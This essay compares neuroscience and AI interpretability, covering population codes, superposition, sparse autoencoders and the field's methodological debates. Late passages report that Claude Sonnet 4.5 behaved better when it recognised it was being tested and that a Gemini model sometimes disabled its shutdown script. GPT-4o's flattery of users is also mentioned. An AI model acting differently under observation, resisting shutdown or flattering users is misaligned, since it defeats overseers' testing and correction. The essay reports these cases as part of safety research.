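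A neuroscientist who records 449 sites in an area with far more neurons sees only part of each activity pattern. Two directions that are perpendicular in the full population can overlap in the recorded part, as the two features do when only one of the rotated neurons is recorded. A code can therefore look superposed when it is not. Researchers can avoid this problem in a language model by recording every neuron in a layer, but they still have to find the layer's features.

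Barrett and colleagues pointed out that artificial networks remained hard to explain even though researchers had full access to them and their units were simple. They inferred that better recording technology is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the brain.

### Exchanges between the fields

Barrett and Ari Morcos had worked together on the experiment that removed selective units from image classifiers. In their review with the neuroscientist Jakob Macke, they proposed that each field use the other's methods. Machine learning could adopt neuroscience's ways of finding a few important directions in the activity of many neurons, and neuroscience could test new analyses on artificial networks first.

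They cited a 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues as evidence that such directions are more than a convenient summary. Animals controlled a device through a decoder that read their neurons' activity. When the researchers changed the decoder, the animals could learn to use the new one if it required activity patterns within the population's usual low-dimensional set, but not if it required patterns outside that set. The result suggests that the population's structure limits what an animal can learn, which tuning curves measured one at a time would not reveal.

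*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) turned the second proposal into a procedure. Grace Lindsay, who had earlier modelled how cells come to mix variables, argued that neuroscientists rarely check whether their analyses lead to correct explanations. In her example, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in noisy images, and a researcher uses a standard neuroscience method to look for separate activity directions for the digit and the noise. If the method finds them, the researcher removes the noise directions. If recognition then improves, the method has given a correct insight, not just a plausible one.

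Lindsay thought single-cell selectivity had already done poorly in tests of this kind, and cited Morcos's experiments among others. But artificial networks cannot test every tool. Most give the same response each time they receive the same input, so they have no natural counterpart to the shared noise that can help or harm a population code in the brain. A researcher could add noise, but would then be studying something the network does not need in order to work.

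In their 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, Andy Zou and colleagues took the population view directly from neuroscience. They cited David Barack and John Krakauer's distinction between explaining cognition through neurons and their connections and explaining it through the activity patterns of whole populations of neurons, and chose the second approach for language models. They gave a model contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and looked for the direction along which its activation vectors differed.

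Contact between the two fields has not always been welcome. Olah gave a keynote by video at Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. The main record is one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), because Olah asked the organisers not to post the talk. He appealed to neuroscientists to help explain language models, and argued that if researchers can't understand these models, which are easier to study, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed with the argument but thought it missed the audience's interests, because many people who wanted to study intelligent systems of any kind had already moved to AI, and those who stayed wanted to understand animals and brains.

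### Feature directions in brain recordings

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, applied the idea of feature directions to brain recordings. They treated each picture's activity pattern as a point and grouped pictures with similar patterns using k-means, which Posani's group later applied to neurons. The centre of each group gave a direction. They then compared these directions with single neurons by how much the pictures that most strongly activated each direction or neuron resembled one another.

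A second program judged the resemblance, because human judgements are slow and expensive. It also took a harder test, in which it saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction and chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. The researchers could make this test harder by using pictures that activated the neuron or direction less strongly, so the test did not depend only on the strongest examples.

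In an image classifier with 256 neurons in the chosen layer, the directions were more interpretable than the neurons, whether the program looked for 128, 256 or 512 directions. Adding the activities of two neurons usually gave a less interpretable unit than the better neuron alone, but some pairs were more interpretable than either neuron. Pairing helped least with neurons that were easy to interpret on their own.

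Klindt's group then analysed three sets of brain data:

| Recordings | Pictures | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 449 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex | 447 faces and 932 other objects | Directions were more interpretable than sites, by at least as much as in the classifier |
| 159 neurons in a macaque face area | 2,100 faces | Directions were more interpretable than neurons |
| Brain scans of 8 people | 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes | Directions were more interpretable than single blocks of tissue and matched better between people and between sessions |

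Some directions in the first data set corresponded to faces, keyboard keys or round objects. Irina Higgins and colleagues published the second data set in 2021 and concluded that individual neurons in this area represent separate, meaningful properties of a face. Klindt's group confirmed that the neurons partly matched the properties learned by Higgins's artificial models, but found that the directions tended to match them better.

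These results support interpreting the visual cortex through directions, but the evidence for superposition, which Klindt's group thought the brain might use, is much weaker. Directions would also be more interpretable than neurons if the features were simply rotated relative to the neurons, without outnumbering them. The recordings cover only part of each area, so they cannot show that the area has more features than neurons. Even for the classifier, finding 512 interpretable directions in 256 neurons does not establish superposition, because several directions could be versions of one feature, as with the San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

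The comparison may also favour directions, because each one starts from a group of pictures that produce similar activity. Such pictures often look alike, so the method partly selects for the quality it measures. Klindt's group found that directions beat neurons even in untrained networks. The program's judgements agreed only moderately with people's, and agreed best in a network's early layers, whereas the monkey recordings came from a late stage of vision. In the brain scans, a direction averages over many blocks of tissue, which reduces measurement noise and could explain some of the better match between sessions.

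Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, proposed a broader theory for brains and AI models. They assume that the world contains far more things to represent than any network has units, and that networks combine them by addition. Sparse coding could then recover the separate features if few enough of them are active at once. The first assumption is plausible for a whole brain but needs testing for any particular area.

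### Rediscovered or inherited

Interpretability researchers inherited much of their view from neuroscience. The agreement between the two fields is therefore weaker evidence that any large network has to be explained through populations than it would be if they had reached that view independently.

The idea of distributed representation came from psychologists and computer scientists in the 1980s, and both fields adopted it. Paul Smolensky, who contributed to the 1986 collection, defined superposition formally in 1990. By his definition, a network uses superposition if its representation of several things together is the sum of its representations of each. Klindt and O'Neill's group tested this on an image network with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activation vectors for the elephant and the ball added up to roughly the vector for both. Smolensky's definition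 does not require more features than dimensions. That part of the modern idea is closest to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation and says that superposition is arguably just this mathematics applied to neural networks.

Interpretability researchers also inherited a method from neuroscience, as sparse autoencoders descend from Olshausen and Field's model of the visual cortex. By 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues had applied sparse coding to word vectors and tested the results partly by using them to predict brain scans. Klindt and colleagues report that in a separate test of interpretability, precision rose from 46 per cent for ordinary compressed vectors to 92 per cent for sparse ones.

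Interpretability may have inherited its early focus on single units from neuroscience. Barrett and colleagues attribute neuroscience's focus on single neurons partly to the difficulty of recording more. Interpretability researchers could see every unit's activity from the beginning, yet they too started by labelling units one at a time. The grandmother cell inspired Le's group, and Bau's group compared its procedure to recordings from patients. Lindsay also notes that the standard layers of image classifiers are modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, which makes it less surprising that such networks contain edge detectors and units that combine several inputs.

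Interpretability's observations are more independent of neuroscience than its concepts are. Researchers didn't need monkey recordings to find that an InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, or that rotating a layer's axes loses most of the units that match a concept. Some of the terminology also developed separately, which is why the Polytope Lens paper had to translate "polysemanticity" for neuroscientists. But researchers who already knew about distributed representations had a ready explanation for these findings and a method for pursuing it. The two fields therefore provide separate measurements that support the population view, though the idea itself has roughly one origin.

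## Whether a conceptual correction strengthens a field

The agreement between the two fields does not show that either of them gained by changing its basic unit. Researchers may drop a concept because they have learned something, or because work with it has stalled and a new vocabulary promises fresh results. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Does the new view keep the old data and explain why the old view seemed right?
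2. Has it made predictions that could have failed?
3. Does it let people read or control the system better?
4. Could evidence count against it, or can it absorb any result?

### The old data under the new view

Neuroscientists have stated the case for populations more and more explicitly. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, reviewed work on shared noise, decoding, neural dynamics and artificial networks, and saw a trend towards treating the population as the essential unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, more cautiously judged that this doctrine was catching up with the single-neuron doctrine and had so far mattered most in the study of movement.

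Zou's group borrowed the distinction from Barack and Krakauer's *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021). They name the view based on neurons and connections after Charles Sherrington, and the population view after John Hopfield, known for his model of memory networks. On the Hopfieldian view, thinking is movement through a space of population activity. They argue that the Sherringtonian view has limited ability to explain cognition.

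The population view does not require researchers to discard tuning curves. It also suggests why cells with one clear preference once seemed typical. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that many earlier studies of the parietal cortex presented these rare "pure" cells as representative.

Cells that respond mainly to one variable are easy to find even in a population without distinct cell types. Suppose we plot each cell by how strongly variables A and B affect its firing, and the points scatter evenly in all directions. About 22 per cent of the cells then lie within 10° of an axis, which means one variable affects each of them more than five times as strongly as the other. An experimenter who kept only these cells would collect many accurate examples of "A cells" and "B cells" from a population that has no such groups.

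The population view preserves more of the old data than of the old explanations. Hubel and Wiesel proposed how a row of thalamic cells could give a simple cell its preferred angle. Barack and Krakauer describe the Hopfieldian (population) view as giving less importance to which neurons are involved and how they connect. But explaining why a particular V1 cell prefers vertical lines still requires studying its wiring. Barack and Krakauer were both on the list of organisers and speakers for a 2023 CCN session on combining the two views, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

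Interpretability does about as well on this question. The observations of curve detectors and the sentiment neuron still hold, and the toy models of superposition offer one possible explanation of why some neurons respond to unrelated features and why they can seem more selective than they are. However, Arora's group showed that part of the case against neurons depended on a choice of measurement, which had made the old view look somewhat worse than it was.

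### Predictions that could have failed

Critics say the population view redescribes recordings without explaining them. This can happen with Georgopoulos's motor cells. Each cell's average rate is b + k × cos(θ), where θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. This cosine is a weighted sum of the movement's rightward, upward and forward components, with weights that depend only on the cell's preferred direction. Single-cell tuning therefore makes the average rates of all 224 cells depend on just those three components.

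A researcher who applied a modern method to these recordings could correctly report that the activity of 224 cells occupies only three dimensions. This would restate the cosine formula without adding anything about how the cortex produces a movement. With only eight movements, the cells' average responses could not have spanned more than eight dimensions, whatever the cells did.

Other population results go beyond the tuning curves. When the monkeys in Rigotti's task made errors, the dimensionality of the neural activity collapsed, and Sadtler's animals learned one kind of decoder more easily than the other. Either result could have been different. *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* (2024) found patterns in human prefrontal recordings that appeared only when the analysis combined several recording sites. The theory has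 also failed some tests. For example, neurons in Raposo's rats mixed variables mainly linearly. These tests concern specific claims about particular populations, though, and the general doctrine that populations are the unit of computation makes few predictions by itself.

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, uses Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can foresee its typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. Mante's account of the prefrontal cortex meets this criterion. Someone who knows that in the colour context the network's state returns to where it started can predict how a burst of motion evidence will affect the decision. The three-dimensional summary of the motor cells doesn't let a reader predict anything they couldn't already predict from the tuning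 curves.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods more harshly in 2017 by applying them to a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time. In 1,565 cases the games still ran normally, and in 1,560 cases none ran. Each of the remaining 385 transistors was needed for some games but not others. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some cells are specific to Donkey Kong, but no transistor is specific to that game. Some transistors also had tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but these revealed little about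 their function.

Jonas and Kording also tried methods for finding patterns across all the transistors. Some of the patterns tracked the chip's internal clock, but they did not show how the chip processes information. The test therefore counts against relying on tuning curves or population summaries alone.

Lindsay reasonably argues that artificial networks make a fairer test than a microprocessor, because they share basic properties with brains, such as units that add up weighted inputs. But she has the same worry as Jonas and Kording, and writes that complicated high-dimensional systems are "easy to find stories in".

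Interpretability researchers have made clearer predictions than this, and some of the clearest were wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. One exception was detecting personal information, where SAE features seemed to do better than other methods, though not when tested only on English text.

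The team would also have predicted that SAEs make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept. A safety check at Anthropic before the 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided a test. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Steering with SAEs did not work better than this simple method.

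Subtracting the direction might itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, if the direction also encoded concepts related to misalignment. Nanda's team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely in this case.

These failures count against SAEs, the most elaborate method for finding population patterns, more than against the view that such patterns matter. The steering direction and the linear probes that outperformed SAEs are also patterns across many artificial neurons.

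### Reading and controlling the system

Devices that decode populations of neurons have improved greatly since Georgopoulos's day. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tried to talk, a neural network turned the activity into probable speech sounds, and language models turned the sounds into words. In the months after surgery, the system stayed 97.5 per cent accurate with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and he used it to converse at about 32 words a minute.

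Nobody could get this accuracy from one neuron, so the device is good evidence that the information a person needs to speak is spread over many cells. It is much weaker evidence for any theory of how the cortex uses those cells. Some of the accuracy comes from the language models, which favour likely words.

Chirimuuta shows that a decoder can work even when its assumptions are false. The population vector assumes cosine tuning and evenly spread preferred directions, and she reports that neuroscientists now reject both assumptions. Uneven directions cause obvious errors when researchers reconstruct a movement from old recordings, but when an animal controls a device live, it sees the result and its brain compensates. In her account, decoders have since become more accurate and harder to understand.

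Single neurons can also control a device. In 2008, Chet Moritz, Steve Perlmutter and Eberhard Fetz temporarily paralysed monkeys' arms and let the activity of motor cortex neurons control the electrical stimulation of the muscles. Single cells could control the stimulation whether or not their activity had previously been related to the movement. Successful control therefore shows what a brain can learn to do with a signal, but it doesn't establish the cells' normal function.

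In interpretability, the strongest attack came from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of research had produced almost no useful results, and that this was predictable because large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists do not follow individual molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly everything. It would omit rare cases first, which is where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect danger to arise.

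This argument counts against explaining a whole model, but not against explaining one behaviour. The attribution graph for the Dallas question left out almost everything about Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet it still predicted the effect when the researchers swapped Texas for California.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed. The population view explains why two of them failed. Researchers synthesised images to excite one neuron and searched for sentences that excite one neuron in BERT, and both methods read neurons one at a time. A third case counts against the population view. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handle one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

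The harshest critics of the mechanistic programme propose representation engineering, the approach of Zou's group, as an alternative. So they think the field has not moved far enough from single units.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to such critics three months later, pointing out that studying networks' internals has often improved them. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a better classifier design by using a method for tracing what a classifier responds to. But Potts conceded that he had no success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem through training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used the model's internals to find or explain it.

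The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year came closer to such a story. Researchers used a direction in the activations to expose behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But the method was very simple and required little understanding of how the model works.

### The turn to practical aims

That combination influenced the decision by Nanda's team to give up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. The team recommends that researchers choose an important real-world goal, then find a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards it. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

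Their own investigation of a Gemini model is an example. The model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers looked for the cause by reading its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied.

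Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which quickly reveals wrong assumptions that a programmer would otherwise discover one at a time. He also thought that methods nobody understands are likely to stop working without warning as models change.

Gao's evidence was that circuits have become much simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group did this by training new models with very few connections, so the result does not yet apply to existing models. This approach also returns to studying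 single units, but does so by changing the network to make its individual neurons interpretable.

A commenter replied that no person could hold in mind all the detail a large model has learned. Even a narrow question is hard to settle, because hidden structure elsewhere could overturn the answer. This seems right as an objection to the word "fully", but Gao can still say that partial explanations can be much better than they are now.

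David Bau, a computer scientist whose group had developed Network Dissection, answered Nanda at a workshop that month. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compared practical interpretability to the spectacle-making of Venice around 1600. Galileo ground lenses from the same glass and pointed them at the sky for no practical reason. Nanda's team agreed that some of the field should follow curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) replied that Nanda and Gao were each partly right.

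Both sides of the dispute accept that a direction across many neurons can represent a concept. They disagree partly about what a network's basic unit is, but mostly about which goals are worth the effort.

### What would count against either view

When applied to single cells, mixed selectivity comes close to fitting every possible result, which would make it useless as an explanation. A neuron that responds to several variables counts as mixed, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* suggests that a neuron that responds to only one may be a mixed neuron that hasn't been tested enough. The paper treats even the Jennifer Aniston cell as a rare extreme on a continuous spectrum. A defender of specialised cells can likewise reinterpret a mixed response as a specialised one, as the "praise" cell showed.

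Pohl and colleagues propose measures that quantify this problem. They define a response's specificity to a feature as the share of the response's variability, measured in units of information, that the feature accounts for. Suppose a neuron fires only for apples that are both ripe and red, and the experimenter shows equal numbers of ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green ones. The neuron's specificity is 0.38 for ripeness but 1 for the combination of ripeness and colour, so the same recording can make it look like a poor or a perfect detector, depending on which feature the experimenter tests.

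Claims about whole populations are easier to test. Posani's group compared the neurons in each region with random clouds of points, and the result in three regions was not the one expected on the category-free view. A claim about a cell's downstream effect can also fail, if silencing the cell changes nothing.

The doctrine that the population is the unit of computation is false for some neural circuits. Fish have two large Mauthner cells in the hindbrain, and a single spike in one of them can start the animal's fastest escape turn, so no population vector is needed to decode the signal. The doctrine is best understood as a generalisation about areas such as the primate cortex, and it might hold in only some regions there.

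The superposition hypothesis can also accommodate opposite findings. A neuron with one meaning can be interpreted as dedicated to a single feature, and a neuron with several as evidence that features overlap. If an SAE lacks a concept, a larger one might contain it. Nanda's team came to see this flexibility as a problem with its own research. During 2024 it had measured progress mainly by how accurately SAEs could reconstruct activations with few active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. The team felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of an arbitrary activation.

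In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that researchers relied too much on intuition, and that this had already led to illusory progress. Their two case studies were single-neuron interpretation and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a test in which researchers set layers of a network to random values and the highlighted parts barely changed, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned, even though they looked sensible. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to use intuition as a starting point for hypotheses that experiments could refute.

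Some researchers have since adopted this standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field. Random-network controls such as Heap's apply the test from saliency maps to SAEs. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. These scores are discouraging, but they show that claims to understand a network can fail, and that they do fail the strictest tests.

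The weak point is that researchers disagree on what a "feature" is. When an expected feature is missing or has the wrong shape, someone defending feature directions can change what counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues' stricter definition of superposition prevents most of this because it counts only recoverable features, but few studies of trained models have met it.

### The cortical column

Moving from the single neuron to a larger unit does not guarantee progress. Neuroscientists had made such a move before, to the cortical column. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported that cells stacked above one another in the cat's touch cortex tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel found columns in the visual cortex whose cells prefer the same angle, and others whose cells prefer the same eye. Many researchers came to see the column as the building block of the whole cortex.

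Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of this work in a 2005 article subtitled "a structure without a function". They focused on the columns for eye preference, which only some species have. If the columns were useful, species with them should see better in some way than species without them, but nobody had found such an advantage. Even within one species, the columns could be clear in one animal and faint in another, or vary across a single animal's visual cortex.

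"Column" had also come to mean any vertical cluster of cells that shared any response property, as well as regularly spaced connections, so it was hard for a new recording to provide evidence against the idea. Horton and Adams concluded that the column had failed as a unifying principle. They proposed no new unit to replace it and called for painstaking descriptions of the cells and circuits of each area.

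The philosopher Philipp Haueis disagreed in part in *The death of the cortical column?* (2021). He argued that different techniques had given the word "column" several local meanings, each useful for a different kind of structure. In his view, the concept no longer picks out a basic building block, but it can still guide research and serve as a warning.

The column does well on the first of the four questions, since Mountcastle's and Hubel and Wiesel's recordings still stand. It does badly on the others, at least as a universal building block. The population view has done better so far because it has supported successful decoders and several risky predictions. Neuroscience kept its measurements when the column failed as a theory, and the field was not discredited. Something similar could happen with feature directions, in which case interpretability would still have its steering experiments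 but no agreed unit.

### The corrections people remember

Defenders of a field in trouble often cite other fields that survived worse trouble. Potts ends by listing theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks as subjects that people once considered obscure or irrelevant. Bau uses Galileo for the same purpose. A reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing a major question of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the passage.

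Such examples are a biased sample. If 20 of 100 fields flourished after changing their basic concept, and historians and scientists later recalled 18 of the successes but only 4 of the failures, 82 per cent of the remembered cases would be successes, although the true figure is 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but remembered examples will overstate the success rate whenever success makes a field more memorable.

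Phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, also revised its basic units. Franz Joseph Gall divided the brain into 27 organs of the mind, and his collaborator Johann Spurzheim reorganised the scheme and increased the number to about 35. This was a conceptual correction of a sort, which kept the old observations but did not make the claims testable or the readings accurate. People remember phrenology as a mistake and rarely cite it as a field that corrected itself.

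The same bias affects the choice of cases here. Neuroscience and interpretability are easy to notice as examples because both are active fields that turned from single units to populations. They also share much of their history, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. It is too early to know whether the change in interpretability will prove a success.

Selection also happens within a field. Lindsay notes that researchers seldom report analyses that yielded nothing, so a method can look more useful than it is. Nanda's team did report its disappointing results, and one commenter thanked Nanda, observing that most people change direction quietly. Published work therefore probably leaves out many abandoned approaches.
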